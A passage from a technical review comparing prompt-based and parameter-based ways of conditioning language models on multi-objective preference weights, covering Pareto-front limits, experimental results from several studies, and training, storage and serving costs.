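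In Rewards-in-Context, MO-ODPO and MAESTRO, by contrast, training changes the model while the preference text is in its input. The model can learn to copy w into its internal states and to act on it there. Suppose that a lower layer has added the same vector c(w) to every position's state h. In the next layer, with M as the combined query and key matrix, the attention score from position i to position j is

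(hᵢ + c)ᵀM(hⱼ + c) = hᵢᵀMhⱼ + cᵀMhⱼ + terms that are the same for every j

The second term depends on both w and j, so w can now change which parts of the request receive attention. This term may do nothing useful in a frozen model, but a developer can make it useful by training M and the layers that produce c. In the bank-teller request, for example, a high harmlessness weight could direct more attention to the words about a false identity.

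Preference conditioning also requires much less than these proofs rule out. Yu and colleagues' result concerns every possible set of answers, but a prompt-conditioned model needs only one good behaviour for each w, and similar weights usually require similar behaviour.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) revisited their question in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* and reached a positive result. As summarized in the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a transformer with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another. One attention head is enough if the depth grows in proportion to the sequence's length. Yu and colleagues describe the transformers in such results as specially designed, so the results do not contradict the limits above. According to the survey, such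 a guarantee does not mean that training will find the solution in practice.

An adapter mixture still acts more directly than a prompt. It can change M, and therefore how any two content tokens interact, in a single layer. A prompt needs one layer to distribute w and later layers to use it, and it takes up some of the capacity the model uses for the request. If all tokens have equal attention scores, a ten-token preference sentence receives 10% of the attention beside 90 tokens of content and 1% beside 990, although training can raise the sentence's scores to compensate.

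The boundary between the routes is less sharp for trainable prefixes. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) treats a prefix at an attention layer as a small adapter running in parallel with it, controlled by λ. Because the prefix acts on each attention head separately, it can make a full-rank change to a head with as many vectors as the head has dimensions (64 in BERT-Base). An adapter needs a rank of 768 to make a full-rank change to the layer's whole output, but it can also modify the feed-forward layers, which a prefix reaches only indirectly. A written instruction is more constrained than a trainable prefix because the model computes the instruction's keys and values from ordinary words.

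### Limits of the weighted sum

Neither route can represent every trade-off, because linear scalarization misses parts of the Pareto front. If C's rewards change from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.4), C becomes one of the missed trade-offs, since it scores 0.4 at every w while A or B scores at least 0.5. With β = 0.1, the best model never gives C a probability above 0.155, and that probability approaches zero as β does.

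Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, explain geometrically why maximizing a weighted score misses some trade-offs. With two objectives, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights w. Maximizing the score moves this line outward as far as it can go while still touching an achievable point. That point can be where the front of best trade-offs bulges outward, but never at the bottom of a dent. A more expressive adapter or a better prompt would not make the trade-offs in the dent reachable by this method.

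Whether the dent matters depends on what the user wants. A model that gives A half the time and B the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both objectives. Lee and colleagues note that if the set of possible models allows such mixing, the achievable averages form a convex set and linear scalarization can find the whole front, apart from the complications of zero weights. They call this an idealization for any single network. An operator could still approximate it by choosing between the two corner settings at random for each request, but every response would then be one of the extremes, even for a user who wanted the moderate answer.

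Reward targets can specify C directly. If the scorer is exact, C is the only response that meets a target of 0.4 on both objectives, so the Bayes formula for target-conditioned models gives it all the probability. This is an advantage of stating targets instead of weights, but Rewards-in-Context's default rule would lose it by converting equal weights into two maximum targets.

Lu and colleagues argue that the problem is especially serious in online reinforcement learning, because the relation between a model's parameters and its average rewards is highly non-linear. This non-linearity can make training harder, but it doesn't show that the front has dents, since a non-linear function of the parameters can still produce a convex set of results.

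Their remedy adjusts the rewards during training. One version multiplies the weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which grows when a new checkpoint enlarges the hypervolume. On Qwen3-8B with GRPO and weights that emphasized accuracy, this raised the average accuracy across the front on mathematics problems from 0.832 to 0.850 and shortened responses from 701 to 619 tokens. With balanced weights, accuracy fell slightly, from 0.832 to 0.825. Fixed weights therefore left room for improvement in the first case. But the factor multiplies the whole sum, so it doesn't change the exchange rate between objectives and cannot by itself make a response in a dent the best one. The second version uses gradients to change the individual weights.

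Linear scalarization also spaces results unevenly. In the original example, with C back at (0.6, 0.6), these are the best model's average scores on the first objective:

| w₁ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.558 | 0.749 | 0.881 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

Raising w from 0 to 0.1 gains 0.19, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 gains only 0.01. If an operator sees little change between 0.9 and 1.0, the model may still be following w perfectly. Lee and colleagues trace the general observation that equal steps in weight can produce unequal gains to a 1997 paper by Das and Dennis.

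### Can one model be near-optimal at every weight?

Even when both routes can represent the best behaviour at any single w, one set of trained parameters has to serve all of them. Lee and colleagues' theory for MAESTRO assumes that it can. Let J(θ, w) be the average weighted reward of a model with parameters θ when it receives w, and let V*(w) be the highest value that any choice of θ could reach at that w. The assumption, called simultaneous ε-realizability, is that some single θ* satisfies

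J(θ*, w) ≥ V*(w) − ε  for every w

Zhong and colleagues also make this assumption, with ε = 0, in their theory for Panacea, so both routes rely on it.

If it holds, θ* is within ε of the best possible result for any weight sampling distribution, including the least favourable one that MAESTRO's training searches for. The reverse is not true, because a model can have the best worst-case score and still be far from optimal at easier weights.

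The assumption removes a conflict between average and worst-case performance. Suppose that 10% of weight vectors are hard for a model to perform well on, and that it can gain one point on the other 90% by losing one point on these. Its average rises by 0.8 while its worst case falls by 1, so the choice of training objective matters. With ε = 0, one model is already the best at every w, so no such trade is possible in principle. MAESTRO's emphasis on difficult weights is useful because real training falls short of that ideal.

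Lee and colleagues divide ε into two parts. The first is the reward lost to the KL penalty, which keeps even π* below the highest possible reward. In the three-response example, always choosing C would give a reward of 0.6 at equal weights, but π* gets 0.558, a loss of 0.042. At (1, 0) the loss is 0.007. The second part is the loss from sharing one network, from the limits of its architecture and from imperfect training. Only the second part can differ between a prompt and an adapter mixture trained with the same rewards, starting model and β.

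The penalty can also act more strongly on a shared model than on specialists. If a model ignored w and trained on weights spread evenly over the simplex, each reward would influence it with an average weight of 1/m, while the penalty would stay at full strength. Lee and colleagues show that dividing β by m would, in this case, restore the specialist's balance between each reward and the penalty. MAESTRO's fronts improved when they made this change, which is consistent with behaviour that does not yet depend fully on w. Those runs also let the model drift further from its starting point, which may explain part of the gain.

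The largest gap between the conditioned model and separate models trained for each w gives a lower bound on ε, provided that the gap is not just noise. MAESTRO matched or exceeded the separate MORLHF models, and Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that conditioning through the prompt does not substantially reduce what the model can express. That is encouraging for the prompt route, but V*(w), the best achievable score, is by definition at least as high as MAESTRO's. Wherever MAESTRO scored higher than MORLHF, the separate model had therefore fallen short of V*(w), and the comparison does not show how far either model was from it.

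## Which route does better when the two are compared directly?

Parameter-level conditioning usually gives users a wider range of trade-offs. Four studies trained both kinds of model on the same tasks. In three, the best parameter-level method did better than a prompt, while in the fourth, a prompt-conditioned model did better on most measures. The studies differ in model size, amount of training and how much care went into the losing method, so the choice of route explains only part of the results.

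### Similar quality, narrower range

Wang and colleagues made the first of these comparisons in 2024, with T5 models that summarized XSum news articles. They trained the prompting baseline with the same objective and for the same number of steps as CLP. When they paired factual consistency with either of the other two rewards, prompting and CLP both largely dominated Rewarded Soups. But prompting's results mostly clustered together, like those of CLP's last-layer variant, so a user who changed w got much the same summary. Full and attention-only CLP produced a much wider range of results.

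Wang and colleagues then had Gemini 1.0 Ultra judge summaries of 2,000 articles. When the weight on factual consistency was 0.8, which favours short summaries, Gemini chose the more concise of two summaries. When the weight on general quality was 0.8, it chose the better one. A method won an article if it won both judgments, or if it won one and Gemini's answer to the other changed with the order of the summaries. Full CLP's win rate was 11.6 percentage points higher than prompting's, and the attention-only variant's was 16.5 points higher. The two led Rewarded Soups by only 4.9 and 9.5 points, so prompting would probably have lost to Rewarded Soups on this test, although its front had looked better in the smaller model. The scoring rule favours methods with a wide range, since a method has to do well at both ends, and it doesn't test balanced settings.

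Karouzos and Aletras found the same difference in range in 2026, with much larger models. They gave LambdaMix and a prompting baseline the same training data, the same number of responses to learn from and the same standardized rewards. These are the results for helpfulness and harmlessness on Qwen3.5-9B:

| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
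| Prompting | 0.7760 | 0.300 | 0.379 |
| MOC | 0.7102 | 0.190 | 0.152 |
| Panacea | 0.6906 | 0.156 | 0.121 |
| Untrained model | 0.6850 | 0 | 0 |

Here LambdaMix also produced better responses at the same weights. At w = (0.5, 0.5) it averaged 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, compared with 5.38 and 8.16 for prompting. On this model and on Qwen3.6-27B, at least one LambdaMix setting dominated every setting of every baseline.

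The hypervolumes for all three tasks show how much the size of the lead varies:

| Task and model | LambdaMix | Prompting | Panacea | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 | 0.440 | 0.373 | 0.367 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.791 | 0.747 | 0.633 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.874 | 0.776 | 0.691 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.707 | 0.697 |
| Mathematics and formatting, Olmo 3 7B | 0.529 | 0.404 | 0.155 | 0.117 |
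| Qwen3-4B | 0.656 | 0.534 | 0.542 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.810 | 0.522 | 0.483 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.890 | 0.572 | 0.497 | 0.479 |
| Rewriting comments, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.386 | 0.332 | 0.395 | 0.342 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.446 | 0.353 | 0.368 | 0.341 |

LambdaMix beat prompting in all ten cases, by 0.04 to 0.32, but prompting beat Panacea in seven of the ten. On Qwen3.5-9B, for helpfulness and harmlessness, prompting was the strongest baseline, ahead of the merged adapters and the sets of separately trained specialists. These tests don't rank one route above the other, because LambdaMix and Panacea both put the preference weights in the parameters and prompting came between them in most cases.

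The comparison with merged adapters is also mixed. Prompting had a higher hypervolume than plain averaging of two specialists' adapters on the three Qwen models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It had a lower hypervolume in the other seven cases, including mathematics on Qwen3.6-27B, where prompting reached 0.572 and averaging reached 0.796.

### Raising a weight can lower its score

Prompting also produced many more reversals, where an objective's mean score falls even though its weight rises. Karouzos and Aletras used eleven weight settings, which gives ten steps for each objective. If scores varied at random, they would fall in about half of those steps.

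Across the four models, LambdaMix had 5 reversals in the 80 steps for helpfulness and harmlessness combined. Prompting had 30 and Panacea had 38, close to the 40 expected by chance. In mathematics, LambdaMix had 4, prompting had 35 and Panacea had 31. The number expected by chance there is slightly below 40, because two settings can tie exactly on a test of 300 problems and ties do not count as reversals.

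The number of reversals under prompting varied widely across models and objectives. On Olmo 3 7B, scores moved almost at random, with five reversals on each objective. Qwen3.5-9B had three in helpfulness and two in harmlessness. Qwen3.6-27B had only one in harmlessness, which varied by 1.2 points, but five in helpfulness. A user could therefore control that model's caution through the prompt, but not reliably its helpfulness.

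Three of LambdaMix's five reversals were on one objective, harmlessness on Qwen3-4B. Its span there was only 0.32, so the steps were small and a little noise could reverse them. A fall of 0.001 adds as much to the reversal count as a fall of a whole point. The count is most informative alongside the span, because a method with a narrow span will show many reversals even if none of them matters.

### Training time and model size

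Prompting may have a narrow range partly because the model is slow to learn to use the text. In Wang and colleagues' tests, full and attention-only CLP responded clearly to w after 10,000 steps, while prompting became steerable only at about 60,000. The caption to the same results calls the improvement slight, and prompting's front was still narrower than full CLP's when training ended at 90,000 steps.

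A prompted model plausibly takes longer than CLP to start responding to the weights. CLP's formula changes the parameters with w as soon as the copies differ, and the difference grows with every update. A prompted model first has to learn that two numbers in a long input predict which responses will be rewarded. Until it does, the rewards for different weights all move the same parameters towards a compromise.

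Prompting also did better with a larger model. It produced only a single point on the front for factual consistency and quality with 60 million parameters, but its results spread out much better with 770 million, though CLP remained more steerable. When Wang and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model on Reddit posts, full and attention-only CLP again largely dominated the other methods. But they trained those models for only 6,000 steps, far fewer than prompting had needed on the smaller model. The short run may have put prompting at a disadvantage, although larger models can learn faster, so the step counts are not directly comparable.

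Karouzos and Aletras's results suggest that size alone does not close the gap between prompting and LambdaMix. For helpfulness and harmlessness, prompting trailed by 0.045 on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.098 on the 9-billion one and 0.059 on the 27-billion one. In mathematics, the gap grew with size, from 0.12 to 0.29 to 0.32. The models are from different generations of Qwen, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. For helpfulness and harmlessness, prompting trailed LambdaMix most on Olmo 3 7B. The Olmo checkpoint appears to be a pretrained model without instruction training, which would make it less able to follow a preference written in the prompt.

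### Conditioning on one risk level

A third comparison replaces the preference weights with a single number. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the user choose how strongly the model should avoid very bad responses. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward, so many good responses can make up for a few terrible ones. Their objective, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), is the average reward over only the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt.

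Suppose a model's ten responses to a prompt score −5, −1, 6, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10 and 10. The ordinary average is 6.5. At α = 0.2, only the worst two count, and the average is −3. A medical service might choose a low α, while someone using the model for fiction might choose a high one.

Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-70M, a small open model, at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They gave the model α as text in the prompt, through its attention layers or through its last layer. In the last two versions, a small network used α to set the proportions for mixing several sets of parameter changes. They did not use α directly as a proportion because its effect on the objective is far from linear, especially near zero.

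Liu and colleagues tested all three versions on writing positive film reviews, avoiding toxic text and giving harmless answers to dangerous questions. Both parameter-level versions generally did better than the trained prompt. The attention version was only slightly ahead of the last-layer version, whereas the gap between the same two options in CLP was wide, perhaps because a single risk level needs less flexibility than a balance between objectives. All three versions were their own, so they had no obvious stake in which one won, and their comparison is less exposed to bias than the others.

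It is less clear that the prompted model lost because it was harder to steer. The worst 80% of a model's responses always average at least as high as the worst 20%, so a model's scores rise with α even if it ignores the setting. The paper's harmlessness scores at four risk levels left out of training show how little conditioning was needed:

| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
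| Conditioned through attention layers | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Trained only for α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Untrained, with α in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |

The model in the second row has no setting to adjust, but it scored within 0.06 of the conditioned model at every level, and the standard deviations across five runs were about 0.2. On film reviews, conditioning appeared to help more at α = 0.8, where the conditioned model scored 0.90 and the other model 0.79, but those scores also had standard deviations of at least 0.2. A prompted model could therefore score lower on this measure because its responses were worse at every level, rather than because it failed to respond to α.

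Varying the requested α while scoring at one fixed level distinguishes the two explanations. Liu and colleagues did this with their own method and found that its worst responses changed smoothly and mostly in the right direction. The third row of the table shows only that a 70-million-parameter model does not follow risk levels before it has been trained on them, so it is not evidence about trained prompts.

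The model's small size also limits how far this result generalizes. Prompting collapsed in Wang and colleagues' 60-million-parameter model but improved in larger ones, so their results would lead us to expect prompting to lose at 70 million. The loss is little evidence of how prompting would do in a model a hundred times larger.

### When the prompt comes out ahead

MAESTRO is the clearest success for putting the weights in the prompt. Lee and colleagues compared it with other methods on Llama 2 7B, using the same training data and basic adapter settings for every method. Their measures include hypervolume, which does not depend on which w produced each result, and the inner product, which is the weighted score w·r averaged over all the weights tested. The inner product therefore also depends on whether the model gives the right kind of response for the w it received.

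In the table, the assistant scores come from BeaverTails and the summarization scores from Reddit posts. Each cell gives hypervolume, then inner product, averaged over five runs. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups that averages specialists trained on mixtures of the rewards instead of on one reward each.

| Method | Where w acts | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Summary quality and faithfulness |
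|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Prompt | 10.59 / 1.32 | 8.87 / 1.51 | 1.48 / 0.60 |
| Bone Soups | Parameters | 9.48 / 1.12 | 6.98 / 1.23 | 1.47 / 0.65 |
| Rewarded Soups | Parameters | 8.79 / 0.98 | 5.54 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.33 |
| Panacea | Parameters | 7.72 / 0.77 | 4.46 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.67 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Prompt | 6.60 / 0.83 | 4.55 / 0.90 | 1.32 / 0.33 |

MAESTRO led on both measures in both assistant tasks, by far more than the variation between runs. For harmlessness and helpfulness, its hypervolume was almost 3 higher than Panacea's, with standard deviations of 0.22 for MAESTRO and 0.32 for Panacea. Results were much closer on summarization, where MAESTRO and Bone Soups nearly tied on hypervolume and Panacea had the best inner product.

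MAESTRO also had the highest worst-case score on both assistant tasks. Lee and colleagues defined this as the lowest weighted score a method obtained at any w, which represents the user it serves worst. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the worst-case score was 0.76 for MAESTRO, 0.41 for Bone Soups, 0.32 for Panacea and 0.02 for Rewards-in-Context.

Below first place, neither route consistently did better. Panacea had a higher hypervolume than Rewards-in-Context for harmlessness and helpfulness, but a slightly lower inner product. For humour, they tied on hypervolume. On summarization, each won by a wide margin on one measure, while MO-ODPO, another prompt-level method, collapsed. A developer who knew only that a method puts w in the prompt could not have predicted whether it would get the best or the worst result in this experiment.

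The task can also make a front narrow. When Lee and colleagues replaced one of the two summarization scorers, MAESTRO's results collapsed to a single point. Even separate models for each w spread out only slightly, because the new pair of rewards conflicted little. The assistant objectives conflict much more, so they are a better test of steering.

### How well did the losing methods train?

In every one of these studies except Liu and colleagues', the researchers' own method came first and a rival method that they had reimplemented did worse. Reimplementing a method can affect how well it performs. Lee and colleagues, for example, could not run Panacea's original code in their setting, so they rebuilt the method and tried three learning rates. They trained Panacea for longer than their own method, MAESTRO, so extra training does not explain MAESTRO's win, but they may have missed a setting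 on which the original Panacea relies.

In Karouzos and Aletras's tests, there is stronger reason to doubt that Panacea learned much. Its hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness was within about 0.01 of the untrained model's on all four models, and its reversals were close to chance. The training settings probably explain this. Panacea's singular values started at zero, and the shared learning rate started at 0.000001 and fell over 500 updates. The optimizer, AdamW, usually moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per update, so a singular value could have reached only about 0.00025.

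Panacea multiplies this value by one entry from each of two vectors, which started at a typical size of 0.02. One direction would therefore change an entry of the model's matrix by about 0.0000001. In LambdaMix, the entries of B could also move by about 0.00025, but LambdaMix multiplies them by entries of A with a typical size of 0.18 and by a scaling constant of 16, which gives a change of about 0.0007. Panacea also has a scaling constant, but even if it were 512, the value Lee and colleagues give for the original method, Panacea's change would still be more than ten times smaller than LambdaMix's.

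This calculation assumes that Panacea used the default learning rate and ignores how changes add up across directions, but it agrees with the results. If it is right, Panacea's training barely changed Qwen3.5-9B, so prompting's lead over Panacea on that model should not count as evidence for the prompt route.

The same caution applies to prompt-level methods. He and colleagues reported that MOC ordered its results perfectly on Llama 2 7B. Karouzos and Aletras's version, on Qwen3.5-9B, had six reversals in helpfulness and four in harmlessness, as many as random scores would have. They had replaced MOC's learned estimates of expected reward with averages over groups of responses, to match the other methods. That change or the new training settings could have removed the control that He and colleagues found.

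### Differences that come with the method

LambdaMix also had more parameters to train than the prompting baseline, with 13.2 million in its two adapters on Qwen3.5-9B compared with 6.6 million in the baseline's single adapter. The extra parameters could have helped. Karouzos and Aletras trained a control that had both adapters but kept the mixture and reward weights fixed. Its hypervolume was 0.820, compared with 0.776 for prompting, so it achieved nearly half of LambdaMix's lead on this measure without preference conditioning.

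The second adapter may be only part of the cause. Five specialists with one adapter each, trained with the same standardized rewards, together reached only 0.741, and doubling the rank from 8 to 16 seems unlikely to account for all of that gap. The starting values in A may also have differed. LambdaMix draws them between −0.35 and 0.35, and smaller values would make a one-adapter model change more slowly at the same learning rate. A prompting baseline with a rank-16 adapter and the same starting range would show whether these two differences explain the gap.

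Adapter size does not explain the difference in helpfulness span, because the two-adapter control had a span of only 0.117. The difference between LambdaMix's span of 1.931 and prompting's 0.300 is therefore better evidence for LambdaMix's form of conditioning than the difference in hypervolume is.

The other studies also suggest that extra parameters are not enough. CLP's last-layer variant adds parameters, yet its results clustered. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the last-layer version added 2.03 million parameters and did slightly worse than the attention version, which added 0.74 million. Increasing the number of parameter sets in the attention version from one to five raised the harmlessness score at α = 0.2 from 7.34 to 8.54, but sixteen sets gave 8.57 and thirty-two gave 8.49.

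The prompts in the LambdaMix comparison were weaker than MAESTRO's. After the user's request, Karouzos and Aletras add a line that lists "pku_helpfulness" and "pku_harmlessness" with their weights but doesn't explain what either objective rewards. MAESTRO's fronts got worse without such explanations.

In two of the three tasks, other instructions in the prompt also contradicted the weights. The mathematics prompt includes an instruction that the model "MUST follow" the formatting requirements, even when the weight on formatting is zero. The rewriting prompt includes a request for a "balanced operating point", whatever the weights are. LambdaMix's prompts contain these instructions too, but LambdaMix applies the weights to the model's parameters, so the weights don't have to compete with other text in the prompt.

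The results are what one would expect from such a conflict. On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights in the prompt changed the number of correct mathematics answers by at most 8 out of 300, compared with 86 for LambdaMix. In the rewriting task, the prompted model's highest and lowest scores for hiding personal attributes differed by one comment out of 111, while those of LambdaMix without separate standardization of each reward differed by 13.

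Real prompts often contain instructions that the developer of the steering method did not write, so a control that still works alongside them has a practical advantage. The test is arguably unfair to prompting, though, because a developer who wanted written weights to work would remove the contradictions. A fair comparison would report results both with and without the conflicting text.

The studies also differed in training. The prompting baseline in the LambdaMix comparison learned from 32,000 responses, and MAESTRO learned from a similar number on BeaverTails, which has about 30,000 training prompts. But MAESTRO used a rank-64 adapter and trained on each batch of responses four times, while the baseline used a rank-8 adapter and trained on each batch once. Prompting took a long time to respond to w during training in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so the larger adapter and extra passes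 could explain much of the difference between MAESTRO's wide fronts and the narrow ones that Karouzos and Aletras found for prompting.

MAESTRO has another advantage that is unrelated to the prompt. It chooses the preference weights it trains on adaptively, whereas Panacea draws them from a fixed distribution. When Lee and colleagues gave MAESTRO fixed distributions on HH-RLHF, its performance fell modestly for harmlessness and helpfulness but substantially for humour and helpfulness. Adaptive choice probably explains part of MAESTRO's lead over Panacea, and a parameter-level method could use it too.

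### Using both routes together

A model can also receive w in both the prompt and the parameters. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding the weights to the prompt of full CLP, which already uses w to average its parameters. The combined model was slightly more steerable than full CLP alone when the rewards were factual consistency and overlap with the reference summary. When the rewards were factual consistency and general quality, there was little difference.

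Full CLP was already highly steerable, which left little for the prompt to add. The combination might be more useful where the parameter-level part is small. For example, a low-rank adapter could make the broad change in behaviour, while a description in the prompt specified what is scored as "humour". Lee and colleagues suggest a similar combination when they describe MAESTRO's choice of training weights as complementary to components that let a conditioned model represent more. None of the four studies tests a small adapter mixture with and without weights written in the prompt.

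### The strongest methods have not been compared

None of these studies compares MAESTRO with LambdaMix, or either of them with full CLP. Lee and colleagues test MAESTRO against Panacea, Rewards-in-Context, the two soup methods and separate models for each w, and also try to reproduce MO-ODPO. Karouzos and Aletras cite CLP but use its prompting version as their baseline, so they don't test the parameter-level version that won in 2024.

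The baselines that the two 2026 papers share don't allow an indirect comparison. Panacea is unsuitable because it seems to have barely trained in one of the papers. The other shared baseline averages separately trained specialists. For helpfulness and harmlessness, MAESTRO's hypervolume was 20% higher than that baseline's on Llama 2 7B, and LambdaMix's was 18% higher on Qwen3.5-9B. These percentages aren't comparable because the two papers measure hypervolume from different reference points. Karouzos and Aletras's point is much further from the scores, which makes the same improvement smaller as a percentage.

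## What does each route cost to train, store and serve?

Training compute depends mostly on the training algorithm and the number of passes through the data, and very little on where the preference weights w enter the model. The routes differ more in storage and serving. A prompt needs no extra parameters for each objective, and requests with different values of w can run side by side, but the text takes up context and a user can contradict it. Parameter-level methods keep w out of the text, but they store anything from a few thousand extra numbers per layer to a whole extra model for each objective.

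### Training time

Lee and colleagues compared training times for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, using Llama 2 7B and an A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory:

| Method | Where w acts | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Prompt | 8.95 |
| Rewarded Soups, two specialists | Parameters | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups, two specialists | Parameters | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Prompt | 20.12 |
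| Panacea | Parameters | 20.37 |
| MORLHF, eleven separate models | One model per w | 101.94 |

One MORLHF run took 9.27 hours, and Rewarded Soups took twice that because it needs two runs. MAESTRO is also a single PPO run, so training a model to serve every w took about as much compute as training it to serve one. Choosing weights adaptively adds only 8 responses to the 64 that PPO learns from in each iteration.

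Rewards-in-Context also puts the preference in the prompt, but it took almost exactly as long to train as Panacea. Lee and colleagues attribute both training times to additional stages or epochs. With a single pass through the data, Panacea would probably have taken about 9 hours too, though its Pareto front might have been worse.

MAESTRO's lead over Rewards-in-Context may be smaller than it looks. Lee and colleagues list 20,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning in their settings, a stage that PPO methods normally do once and share between runs. The table gives 18.53 hours for two runs, which is two elevenths of the 101.94 hours for eleven runs. Two runs would take more than that share if the table counted the supervised stage once per method, so it apparently leaves the stage out, unless every run repeated it. The 20.12 hours for Rewards-in-Context presumably include its own 20,000 supervised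 steps.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues found the opposite, with Rewards-in-Context taking fewer GPU hours than Rewarded Soups. On HH-RLHF, Rewards-in-Context took 153.2 GPU hours with both rounds of newly generated data and 54.0 without them. Rewarded Soups took 622.7 for two PPO runs, and multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORLHF) took 1,477.1 for five, one per weight vector. Their claim that Rewards-in-Context needs about 10% of MORLHF's GPU hours is based on this comparison, so the percentage depends on the number of weight vectors. The difference between five runs and two implies about 285 hours per PPO run. That leaves 53 hours for a shared supervised stage, close to the 54.0 hours of Rewards-in-Context's own first stage. At those rates, MORLHF would have taken about 3,190 hours for eleven weight vectors, and Rewards-in-Context would have needed 5% of that.

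Dataset size probably explains much of the reversal. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 training prompts and BeaverTails about 30,000, so a one-pass PPO run is about five times shorter on BeaverTails. The first stage of Rewards-in-Context lasted 20,000 steps in both papers. At eight examples per step, the number Yang and colleagues used, that is one pass through HH-RLHF but more than five through BeaverTails. In 2024, Rewards-in-Context took 0.54 times as much compute as one PPO run. Multiplying that by the ratio of the dataset sizes gives 2.9, not far from the 2.2 in the newer table.

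Karouzos and Aletras offer a cleaner comparison of the two routes, because LambdaMix and their prompting baseline use the same algorithm. These are their counts for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Method | Training runs | Responses generated | Adapter parameters stored | Weights available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Prompting | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | Any |
| Two merged specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
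| Routing among adapters | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | Any |
| Five specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | Five |

The table gives the number of responses, and the hours may differ somewhat because the preference text makes every prompt longer, a second adapter adds some computation, and a model that learns to write longer answers takes more time to generate them.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, prompting took longer than CLP to become steerable. Equal training budgets may therefore not produce equally steerable models, and a developer who trains until the model follows w may spend more on the prompt route.

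The advantage of training once grows with the number of objectives. At 9.27 hours per run, MORLHF with weights in steps of 0.1 would take about 610 hours for three objectives and 2,650 for four, while Rewarded Soups would take about 28 and 37 hours. A conditioned model still needs only one run, although it has more trade-offs to learn. Zhong and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train one Panacea model on ten objectives, including humour, formality and creativity. Rewarded Soups needed ten models for the same task.

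A developer also has to find settings that work. When Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO, they considered three learning rates, three weight sampling distributions and two values of β, which would make 18 combinations in a full grid. If every new pair of objectives requires a search like this, the search can affect total compute more than the choice among the methods in the first table.

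### Storage

Consider a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in a language model. The table gives the number of parameters each method trains and stores for it:

| Method | Formula | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with one rank-8 adapter | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Panacea, with eight shared components | (8 + m) × 8,192 + 9 | 81,929 | 90,121 | 147,465 |
| LambdaMix, with a rank-8 adapter per objective | m × 8 × 8,192 | 131,072 | 196,608 | 655,360 |
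| Full CLP | m × 4,096² | 33.6 million | 50.3 million | 167.8 million |

The 9 in Panacea's formula is its eight shared singular values plus its learned scale. The first three methods also need the frozen original matrix, which has 16.8 million parameters. CLP's copies replace that matrix, so with two objectives full CLP stores 16.8 million more parameters than an ordinary model. If users can also choose the KL penalty, CLP must also keep the original matrix.

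CLP need not copy every matrix. If a model has N parameters and CLP copies S of them for each objective, the total is

mS + (N − S)

Each objective after the first adds S parameters, so the attention-only variant grows much more slowly with m than full CLP does.

Zhong and colleagues call Panacea one model, while Lee and colleagues list it as more than one because it keeps separate parameters for each objective. In this example, each objective has only 8,192 of these parameters, or 0.05% of the matrix, so "one model" is the more informative description.

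An adapter's rank can affect the parameter count more than the route does. MAESTRO's rank-64 adapter has 524,288 parameters for this matrix, four times as many as LambdaMix's two rank-8 adapters combined. A prompt-level method can therefore need more parameters than a parameter-level one, although its adapter doesn't grow with m.

The difference in storage between a prompt and an adapter mixture is tiny compared with the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, LambdaMix's adapters for Qwen3.5-9B take up 26 MB and the prompting baseline's take up 13 MB, while the model itself takes up about 18 GB. The five specialists' adapters take up only 66 MB in total. Storage is mainly a reason to avoid keeping full copies of the model.

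Full copies also take a lot of memory to train. AdamW keeps two running averages for every trainable parameter, usually at four bytes each. For two full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages alone take up 112 GB, more than an 80 GB A100 can hold. For LambdaMix's two adapters, they take up about 0.1 GB. Optimizers that store less per parameter reduce the 112 GB, but full copies still need far more memory than the adapters.

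### Serving requests with different weights

A busy server processes many requests in one batch. To generate each token, it must read the model's parameters from memory, and batching lets the requests share each read. This works best if every request uses the same parameters.

With prompt-level conditioning, one request in a batch can contain "80% helpful" and the next "20% helpful", and the server treats them like any other two prompts. Once the operator has merged the trained adapter into the model, the only overhead is the preference text.

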